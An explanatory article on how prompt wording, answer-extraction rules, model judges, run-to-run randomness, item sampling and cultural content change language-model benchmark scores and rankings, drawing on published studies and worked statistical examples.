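# How prompt wording, the choice of grader and cultural content change language-model benchmark scores

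## How a benchmark score is produced and what can move it

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. Its makers collect a fixed set of questions or tasks, and evaluators run a model on the whole set and report how much it got right. Most new benchmarks are for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, which take in and produce text. Developers publish scores when they release a model, leaderboards rank models by them, and companies consult them when choosing what to deploy. Benchmarks have also shaped the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped to dry up funding for AI, and how an image benchmark, ImageNet, helped to revive it in 2012.

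A benchmark score depends on the model and on choices made by whoever runs the test, including how to phrase the instructions, how to read the answers, and who or what marks them. When Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on a set of hard science questions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, put the same questions to the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes the gap to different evaluation settings, but could not trace the cause further because people who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt and settings they used.

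### The common benchmarks

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps and have a single number as the answer. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer even with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access score 34% on GPQA, and experts in the field score 65%. Evaluators mostly use its hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond, which the Claude example above also uses.

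GPQA is no longer much help in identifying the best model. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls it "clearly saturated", meaning that top models score close to the ceiling. Researchers who study measurement still use all of these sets, along with BIG-bench Hard (27 varied reasoning tasks), HumanEval (164 Python problems) and SWE-bench Verified (500 software engineering tasks, graded by running the model's code against a test suite).

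### From one question to a ranking

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example that covers most of the process. It starts with an item from MMLU. An item is one question or task together with its answer key or scoring criteria. The question here is what happens if the Fed, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market, and the correct option is (A), the money supply will increase.

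The evaluator puts each benchmark item into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every item. MMLU's original template opens with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, adds up to five worked examples, then gives the item and ends with the word "Answer:". The wording can differ between evaluators running the same benchmark. Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on why benchmarking is hard, compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond. The prompt in OpenAI's simple-evals includes instructions to think step by step and to finish with a line in a set format. Groq's openbench requires the same last line but leaves out the step-by-step instruction. EleutherAI's evaluation harness includes the step-by-step instruction but sets no format for the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss code includes only an instruction to give the letter of the chosen option. The libraries' default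 temperatures, which control how much chance enters the choice of each word, range from 0 to 1.

The next step is answer extraction, which means finding the final answer in the output and comparing it with the key. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. When a model writes out its reasoning first, evaluators usually search the text for a pattern or give it to a second model. In the bond example, the prompt told two models to output only the answer. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot, repeated option (A) word for word. LLaMA-13B, the untuned model from which Vicuna was made, replied with a sentence saying that the Fed buys bonds to increase the money supply. That is right in substance but contains no letter, so a rule that looks for a letter scores it 0, while a human reader would probably give it 1.

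Zheng and colleagues then added an open-ended question, asking for three examples of how the purchase affects the user's daily life. This question has no answer key, so grading it takes some judgement. They used a model judge, GPT-4, to pick the better of the two answers, which is called pairwise judging. In pointwise judging, the grader scores each answer by itself. LLaMA repeated the phrase about the money supply three times. Vicuna wrote a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment, and GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer, calling it relevant and accurate.

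Most people would pick Vicuna too. But its first example says the Fed's purchases may raise the cost of mortgages and car loans, which is backwards, because buying bonds raises their price and so lowers interest rates. An economist marking for accuracy would have caught that. The verdict depends on who grades and what they are told to look for.

Culture affects this item in two ways. It is written for readers who know what the Fed is, and the quality of an example from "daily life" depends on where the user lives and where the grader imagines the user lives.

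The last steps are arithmetic. In the notation of Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers item j correctly under template i, and 0 otherwise. With J items, the score under template i is

S_i = (1/J) Σ_j Y_ij

which is just the share of correct answers. Sorting the models by S_i gives the ranking.

### Scores can move without ranks, and ranks without scores

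Suppose three models answer the same items under three templates, with these invented scores in percent.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 64 | 71 | 69 | 8 | 4.4 |
| B | 71 | 63 | 70 | 68 | 8 | 4.4 |
| C | 70 | 59 | 72 | 67 | 13 | 7.0 |

The range is the highest score minus the lowest. For the standard deviation, model A's scores differ from their mean by +3, −5 and +2. The squares of these differences add up to 38, dividing by one less than the number of templates gives 19, and the square root of that is about 4.4. With a hundred templates, one can look at the whole distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues read the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could get from the model, and the 5% quantile as what an unskilled one might get.

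Rank correlation measures how similarly two templates order the models. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both templates put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (ties need a small correction). Between templates 1 and 2, the models lose 8, 8 and 11 points, but their order stays the same, so tau is 1. Between templates 1 and 3, no model moves by more than 2 points, but C goes from last to first. Only A and B keep their relative order, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. Spearman's rho, which is calculated from the differences in rank, is −0.5.

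The ranks change because the models are one point apart. The same small shifts would not have changed the ranks if the models were ten points apart. C's developer could also publish only the results from template 3 and truthfully report first place.

Rewording an instruction can change how real models rank. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) found a BIG-bench Hard task on which one model, T0pp, ranked first under one instruction and ninth under a paraphrase of it. For 15 of the 25 tasks they examined, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative tau, meaning that the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. Those are the worst pairs out of well over a hundred paraphrases per task, and the models were small ones that are now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that such reversals can happen than of how often they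 do. Small gaps between models are still normal, at least on coding leaderboards, where Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* notes that a few points often separate the top places. In Anthropic's own experiments, changing the computing resources available to the agent shifted scores on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, by 6 points.

Agreement between graders needs a different number, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

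κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Two people on the team of Mizrahi and colleagues checked whether machine-written paraphrases of BIG-bench Hard instructions were correct. They agreed on 91.6% of them, but kappa was only 0.49. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83.5%. That left 16.5 points to gain, and the annotators gained 8.

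### Randomness, items and design choices

A model's score may differ between two runs of the same test, even when nothing has been changed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each at random from a list of likely ones. Answers often vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the main cause. A server handles each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

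How much this matters varies a lot:

- Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times at temperature 0 and saw accuracy differ by 5 to 15% on some tasks.
- *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives calmer figures. Over three runs with different random seeds, almost 90% of results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small benchmarks, and the worst, with 100 questions, had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.
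- Agents, which take many steps per task, are less steady. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, across 60,000 recorded attempts.
- Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated each test 30 times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so roughly one run in eight would have failed to show the better model ahead.

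A second kind of variation comes from the choice of items, and it would remain even if every model answered the same way every time. The items are a sample of all those that could have been written, and another sample would have been a little easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that get 50 and 52 out of 100 true-or-false questions right. The number correct has a standard deviation of about 5 from the choice of questions alone, so a lead of 2 is little evidence that one model is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score S on J right-or-wrong items, √(S(1 − S)/J). For a model at 77%, the standard error is 3 points on GPQA Diamond and about 0.35 points on MMLU's 14,079 test items.

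Comparing two models item by item on the same set can detect smaller differences than comparing their overall scores, because the same items tend to be hard for both. Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points on HumanEval to be distinguished by their overall scores, but by only 2 to 4 points if they are compared item by item and the results are averaged over repeated runs.

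NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar items. Only estimates of generalized accuracy have to account for variation due to which items happened to be selected.

Design choices (the template, the extraction rule, the grader and the hardware) can matter much more than chance. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of model judges that mark tool-using agents, found that one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts moved by at most 0.6 points as its temperature changed, but fell by 4.8 to 6.5 points when a one-sentence instruction replaced a structured scoring guide. With another judge and another model to mark, this effect differed in size and, on hard queries, in direction. Sometimes the template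 hardly matters. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.

More items help with some of this and not with the rest. Suppose an evaluator uses J items, V templates and K runs per item under each template. In a simplified form of the model that Messing (2026) sets out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, the variance of the average score is

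σ²_item / J + σ²_run / (J·V·K) + σ²_template / V

Each σ² is a variance component, the part of the variation that comes from one source. Adding items shrinks the item term, and also the run term if the chance errors on different items are independent. Repeating runs shrinks only the run term, with diminishing returns. In one of Miller's examples, where item difficulty is evenly spread, a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

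The template term does not contain J, so adding items does not shrink it. If a template lowers the model's score by 2 points on average, it does so with 200 items or 20,000. A template can also help on some items and hurt on others, and those differences average out, but the common shift remains. Suppose the common shift has a standard deviation of 2 points, and items and runs together contribute 3 points with 200 items. The true uncertainty is then √(4 + 9), or 3.6 points. With 20,000 items, the contribution from items and runs drops to 0.3, but the true uncertainty only falls to 2.0. An evaluator who computes error bars from the items alone will report 0.3. Messing found this pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models. The usual 95% intervals contained the right value less and less often as the data grew.

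### Why culture is different

Two good templates express the same task in different words, so any difference between their scores is an artefact, and averaging over many templates gives a closer estimate of a single underlying quantity. The cultural content of the items partly determines what that quantity is. In one MMLU law item, a salesman ignores a no-trespassing sign and is hurt by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Whether he can recover damages depends on which jurisdiction's law applies. Similarly, MMLU's professional medicine items come from practice material for the United States Medical Licensing Examination.

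Suppose someone replaced the law items with items on Indian law and a model's score dropped. The drop would reflect a real weakness in the model's knowledge of Indian law, not a measurement error. Averaging the two scores would measure a mixture of the two subjects, in proportions chosen by whoever wrote the test, rather than a more fundamental ability. The mistake would be to read the original score as a measure of legal knowledge in general. This is a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure.

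Cultural content can also distort a score, as a bad template can. One GSM8K problem is about Tina, who buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, and another is about Mrs. Lim, who sells milk by the gallon for dollars. If a model can do the arithmetic these problems are meant to test but misunderstands the setting, it loses points for something unrelated to arithmetic.

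## Instructions, answer formats and the extraction of answers

An evaluator who uses a benchmark's questions unchanged must still choose the text around them and a method for extracting answers from the model's output. Both choices affect scores, sometimes by tens of points. Early studies mostly attributed these differences to the models, which seemed to fail questions they had just answered correctly when a word or punctuation mark was changed. Later studies found that some of these failures were correct answers that the scoring software had missed.

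### What can vary around a question

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, collected more than 250 million outputs from small open models on 7,800 multiple-choice questions. They varied five parts of the template:

| Part of the template | Examples | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Different wordings of the request to answer | 13 |
| Option labels | Capital letters, numerals, Roman numerals, Greek letters | 6 |
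| Separator between options | New line, comma, semicolon, vertical bar | 7 |
| Order of the options | Original order, correct option first | 6 |
| Worked examples | None or five | 2 |

Multiplied together, these make 6,552 ways to present each question, and none of them changes what it asks.

A prompt's layout can vary in many ways. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar, a set of rules that turns one format into others with the same meaning. If the original format labels its two fields "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separates them with a pair of vertical bars, the rules can change the capitalization, the colons or the bars, but not the words. If they change the option labels from letters to Roman numerals, they also change any mention of those labels in the instruction.

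Worked examples show the model how to do the task. They also show what form the answer should take, which makes the answer easier for software to find.

### Two ways to read an answer

Some evaluators, including MMLU's creators, take the most probable option letter as the model's answer, so the model generates no text. This method takes little compute and always produces an answer.

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters can misrecord the model's choice if its reply would not have started with one of them. Suppose a template ends with "Answer:" and the model gives B a probability of 60% and A 20%. The evaluator records B. If the template instead asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", the most likely first token is "I", with perhaps 99%, and the four letters share some of the remainder. If A gets 0.12% and B gets 0.09%, the evaluator records A, even if the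 model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option B". These probabilities are invented, but the second template comes from a study discussed below.

Some evaluators compare the probability of each option's full text instead, with a correction for length. This does away with the letters, but Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that it usually lowers accuracy. (This is a different Zheng from the one whose team built MT-Bench.)

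The alternative is to let the model write its answer and then extract it from the text. A simple rule checks the first character, while a more careful one searches for phrases such as "the answer is". Habba and colleagues picked the option closest in meaning to the output. Evaluators can also give a model judge the question, the correct answer and the output, and have it decide whether the output matches the correct answer.

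Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found out by accident how much the rule matters. They tested five open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions. With four ordinary templates, the models averaged 79.6%. With a fifth template, which asked for step-by-step reasoning and then a letter on the last line, accuracy collapsed. The scoring rule gave credit only if the output, or its last line, began with the correct letter. The models tended to start with words like "Let" or "Looking" and to put the letter in the middle of a sentence. The two authors then scored the same outputs in other ways:

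| Way of reading the answers | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| First letter of the output or of its last line | 14.2% |
| Search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" | 75.5% |
| Have the model add one final letter to its own text | 80.8% |

One of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 10.4%, 71.0% or 89.6% depending on the method. The phrase search did worse on it because the model often repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

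All five models scored below 25% under the original rule. A model that knows nothing about science should still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so a much lower score suggests that something is wrong with the scoring.

### How researchers established the effect

Sclar and colleagues measured how prompt formatting affects accuracy on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task they sampled ten formats from their grammar and recorded the spread, meaning the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The median spread was 7.5 points across the open models they tested, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. GPT-3.5, tested on more formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The spread persisted with larger models, instruction tuning (extra training on following instructions) and more worked examples.

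Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so using the same format for every model did not make the comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with the much larger LLaMA-2-70B on pairs of formats. In 14% of pairs, each model led by at least 2 points under one of the two formats. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so an unlucky choice of items does not explain them.

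Most of these results came from the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options. When Sclar and colleagues instead required the written output to start with the expected answer, the spreads were even larger.

Mizrahi and colleagues did the same for the wording of instructions. Some of their largest effects came from tiny edits on LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks. In a task that asks for a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of the model Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For another model, Nous-Hermes, replacing a full stop with a colon raised accuracy from 4% to 65%.

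Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings from all the paraphrases of a task agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard.

Some of these numbers look suspicious in the same way as the ARC-Challenge collapse. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4% when asked which of two words is longer, and 70% when the same two words were in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so it is more likely that the scoring script did not accept the form of many answers than that the model almost always chose the shorter word. Mizrahi and colleagues suspected an error in that script on another LMENTRY task, and they scored the BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which they called "somewhat strict".

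Zheng and colleagues looked at the order of the options. They took MMLU and moved every correct answer to the same position. These are the results for four of their models, in percent:

| Model | Original order | All correct at A | All correct at B | All correct at C | All correct at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
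| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |

Each of the four comes first in at least one column because of a preference for particular answers. On a sample with equal numbers of each correct letter, LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D only 16%.

But no real benchmark puts all its answers at D. Each model's average over the last four columns is within about a point of its original score, because a biased model loses on the other letters what it gains on one. So the table is strong evidence that models have this bias, but only weak evidence that ordinary MMLU scores are wrong by anything like these amounts.

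Earlier work, including Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), had mostly attributed models' bias towards certain options to position, such as coming first or last. Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of an option's position from that of its label. For each letter, they calculated the percentage of questions with that correct answer that the model got right, and used the standard deviation across letters to measure bias. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the labels, so that B might stand next to the first option or the last, left it at 5.1. Removing the labels and asking the model to write out the option cut it to 1.0. Most of this model's bias therefore came from the letters themselves. The results for other models were less clear, and LLaMA-30B kept a pronounced bias even without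 labels.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) found in *When Benchmarks Are Targets* that small changes to the order and labels of answer options can alter models' leaderboard rankings as well as their scores.

The DOVE dataset then combined all these variations. In its most extreme result, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, on a set of sentence-completion questions called HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. The order of the answer options probably explains much of this range. One order always puts the correct option first, so a model that tends to choose the first option regardless of the question would score close to 100% with that order and close to zero with one that always puts the correct option later. The effect of each variation was much smaller when averaged over the others. For example, different wordings of the instruction changed Mistral-7B's accuracy by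 8 points. Adding five worked examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores, but it stayed above 20 points in the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted.

It's less clear which models are sensitive to prompt wording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that, on MMLU, sensitivity falls with size within a series of models, is lower after instruction tuning, and drops substantially when a first worked example is added to the prompt. Size is a poor guide across families, though. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and found correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 between size and the spread in scores across templates, none statistically significant. In judging whether film reviews are positive, Phi-4-mini's scores varied by 8 points across templates, while those of Mistral-7B, which is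 almost twice as large, varied by 50.

### Is it an artefact of answer extraction?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the previously reported prompt sensitivity came from the way evaluators read the answers. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, with twelve templates for each. The multiple-choice templates differ in their instructions, option labels (letters or numbers) and requested answer format. Hua and colleagues scored the outputs with the usual automatic methods where these existed, and again with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

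The clearest result is for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. When it was scored by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the mean rank correlation between templates (Spearman's rho, for the four open models) from 0.30 to 0.92.

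The 25% at the bottom of that range is again the score for guessing. Gemma-2 averaged 90% when the judge graded its written answers, so a lack of school science knowledge clearly did not cause its low scores under the bad templates. On this benchmark, Hua and colleagues are right that the method of extracting answers caused nearly all of the variation.

Three other results support them:

- MATH, a set of competition problems, already has a careful extraction rule, which simplifies expressions and checks whether two of them are equivalent. Rankings there were equally stable with the rule and with the judge (0.96 in both cases).
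- Two older models also became steadier. The standard deviation of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 14 points to 2, so the improvement isn't just a matter of newer models coping better with odd prompts.
- Three students marked 3,600 of the answers by hand, and on most benchmarks their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

Hua and colleagues write that Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge still varied by 0.17, or 17 points, but they also report a standard deviation of 0.5 points. One of these figures must be wrong, because twelve scores spanning 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The standard deviation appears twice in the paper and fits the other numbers, so the 0.17 may be a typo for 0.017.

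A more important problem is that the comparison changed two things at once. For multiple-choice questions, the automatic method used probabilities from before the model wrote anything, while the judge graded a written answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from letting the model write and how much from using a judge. Karmakar and Chatterjee's phrase search closed 94% of the gap on ARC-Challenge using only a pattern, which suggests that a judge is often unnecessary. Judges also add some variation. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

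Whether a missed answer counts as an artefact also depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure how much science a model knows, it shouldn't matter whether the model writes "B" or "the second option". But if a company plans to feed the output into software that accepts only a letter, a model that writes a sentence has failed at something the company needs.

### What remains when the answers are read properly

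ARC-Challenge supports Hua and colleagues' argument most strongly, but their results across all three multiple-choice benchmarks are more mixed. The first three columns of numbers show mean rank correlations between templates. The last shows the share of questions that Gemma-2 got right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve, according to the students.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities, 4 open models | Judge, same 4 models | Judge, all 7 models | Same result under all 12 templates |
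|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 52% |

The figures for all seven models look the best, but they aren't comparable with the first column. Hua and colleagues had no option-probability scores for the proprietary models, so these models appear only under the judge, and including them raises the correlation by itself. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest proprietary model averaged about 3 points more than the strongest open model. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models, 12 match an open model with a proprietary one. If the order within those pairs rarely changes, the correlation rises even if no model becomes more stable.

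For a fair comparison, the models must be the same four in both cases. Their average rank correlation between templates on GPQA Diamond rose from 0.15 to 0.50, which is a real improvement, but the ranking was still not stable. With four models, Spearman's rho is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the change in each model's rank. If the first and second models swap places, and so do the third and fourth, each model moves one place and rho is 0.6, which is still higher than the GPQA average of 0.50.

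The students' marks, which covered 50 questions per benchmark, lead to a similar conclusion. On GPQA, Gemma-2 got 24 of the 50 questions right with some templates and wrong with others. Hua and colleagues call the rate of perfect agreement "notably high" and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Their conclusion is reasonable for ARC-Challenge but not for GPQA.

Agreement across all twelve templates is a demanding standard, because a single odd result is enough to break it. The paper's tables also give Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, with the templates as the raters. For GPQA it is 0.67, which means that two templates disagree about a third as often as they would by chance. Two right-or-wrong results would disagree by chance at most 50% of the time, so two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most about 16% of the questions.

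The average stays steady even though the results on one question in six change, because the changes go both ways and mostly cancel out. For example, a model might get 60 out of 100 questions right under one template. Under a second template, it might fail 10 of those and get 10 others right. Its score would still be 60%, although the results had changed on 20 questions.

In general, if b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the score on J questions falls by

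(b − c) / J

If each change is equally likely to go either way, b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). On GPQA Diamond, 16% of the 198 questions is about 32, so the standard deviation is √32, or 5.7 questions, and two templates would typically differ by about 3 points. On a benchmark with 1,000 questions and the same rate of change, they would typically differ by about 1.3 points.

A difference of 3 points is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, as small models probably have on a test as hard as GPQA. It doesn't change the ranking when the scores are far apart. On MATH, GPT-4.1 mini was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 68% of the questions, yet the ranking of the models barely changed.

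Some of these changes have little to do with wording. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) asked models the same questions five times with the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, changing only the random seed. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, varied by 2.3 points, but the model chose the same option all five times on only 38% of the questions. When a model gives two answers similar probabilities, almost any disturbance can change which one it chooses. Hua and colleagues always took the most likely token, so the disturbance in their tests came mainly from the template.

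A model can also be consistent but inaccurate. The most consistent model in that experiment, Qwen2-7B, was the smallest of the nine and one of the least accurate. It mostly gave the same wrong answers every time.

Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates always list the options in the same order, put the instruction before the question, and include no worked examples. Other studies have varied the order of the options and the position of the instruction, and have read written answers.

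Nalbandyan and colleagues tested the effect of option order by moving the correct answer to each position in turn, as Zheng and colleagues had done, but they let the models write out their answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro still varied by 4 to 13.5 points, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-405B and the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B were one point apart with one arrangement (70.5% against 69.5%) and 12 points apart with another (75% against 63%). Failures to extract answers are unlikely to explain these differences, because the prompt, and therefore the form of the answer, was the same throughout.

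Nalbandyan and colleagues also tried ten prompts with a fixed option order. One, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, lowered accuracy so sharply for every model that they left it out of their analysis. They call this "a curious phenomenon", but a fairly obvious possible cause is that the prompt leaves no room to work out the answer first. If so, the models really did answer worse, and a better extraction rule would not remove the drop. Across the other nine prompts, accuracy on MMLU-Pro still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points. Some of those prompts asked for reasoning and some didn't, so this range mixes the effect of wording with the effect of reasoning.

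The position of the instruction can greatly affect scores on short inputs. Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction and the list of labels to the front of the prompt, before the text to classify. On two tasks with single-sentence inputs, all five of their main models scored lower, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 75% to 28% on sorting news items by topic. The same change made little difference on the two reasoning benchmarks and sometimes helped.

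They suggest that models might treat a sentence separated from its instruction as text to continue rather than classify, but they did not test this. A scoring rule that missed answers in an unexpected form could produce the same pattern, so it isn't yet clear how much of this drop is due to the models.

### When the template changes the ranking

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of the prompt on scores with the score gaps between models in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents using three prompts: a one-line request, the benchmark's normal prompt, and a detailed one that asked for four specific sections. The overall score, from 0 to 1, averaged two measures of similarity to a reference summary and one of factual correctness.

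The typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, which is about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. The choice of prompt therefore hardly matters for avoiding a bad model.

The choice of prompt matters a lot to someone who wants to know exact ranks, because individual models moved by up to seven places. The average Kendall's tau between prompts was 0.68, so about 84% of model pairs kept their order and about 17 of the 105 pairs swapped. Most of the movement was in the middle of the table, where a change of 0.01 or 0.02 in score moves a model several places. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading their rankings as broad tiers. They tested only one task, using three sensible prompts that weren't chosen to help a particular model.

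Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied what happens when someone picks the prompt for an embedding model. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and search systems use them to match queries with documents. Many recent ones accept a short instruction along with the text. They don't write answers, so any sensitivity to the instruction's wording can't come from an extraction rule missing an answer.

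One study ran six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 prompts for each dataset, and ranked the models by the total points they earned for their places on each one. Changing the prompt usually made a moderate difference, with a median standard deviation of 2 to 6% of a model's average score. For some combinations of model and task, the standard deviation was 30 to 45% of the average.

They then chose prompts to favour one model at a time:

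- When the favoured model got its best prompt on every task and its rivals got their worst, any of the six could come first. This included bge-small, which was last with the default prompts.
- When the favoured model got its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults, the changes were smaller. For example, bge-large rose from fifth to third.

The worst-case version requires one person to control the prompts for every model. That doesn't happen on a public leaderboard, but it can in a paper or product announcement where a developer runs all the comparisons. Anyone who submits a model to MTEB, the main benchmark for embeddings, can do the milder version, because contributors can set their own prompts. This doesn't have to be dishonest, since a developer might just report the prompt that worked best during development. Most of the models in the study had official scores above their median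 score across prompts.

The default prompts suit the BGE models badly on several tasks, so part of bge-large's rise from fifth to third may have come from removing an unfair handicap. All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones might be steadier.

Language models have similarly tended to score higher with the published prompt. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on LMENTRY, the benchmark's original instructions gave a higher score than the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases.

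## Rewording the question itself

A prompt template adds text around a question without changing it. Evaluators can also reword the question itself, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding typos or telling the same problem as a story, while trying to keep the meaning and correct answer the same. People rarely phrase requests the way benchmarks do, so scores on reworded questions may better predict how a model will do in ordinary use. But rewording can accidentally change what a question means or make it unclear, in which case a wrong answer isn't evidence of a weakness in the model.

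Three studies from 2026 disagree about how much rewording matters. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report enormous effects. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, report moderate ones. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, find that typos do real damage but that paraphrases barely change most models' scores. All three tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, with these results in percent:

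| Study | Rewording | Benchmark | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | About 20 versions of each question, all of which the model must get right | MMLU | 62.2 | 16.4 |
| Kostić and colleagues | One version with synonyms | MMLU | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Kostić and colleagues | One version with changed syntax | MMLU | 62.8 | 60.5 |
| Romanou and colleagues | One paraphrase with different words | Mean of six multiple-choice sets | 43.5 | 46.2 |

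The model is the same in every row, so the differences must come from how the studies count failures, which questions they use and how good their rewordings are.

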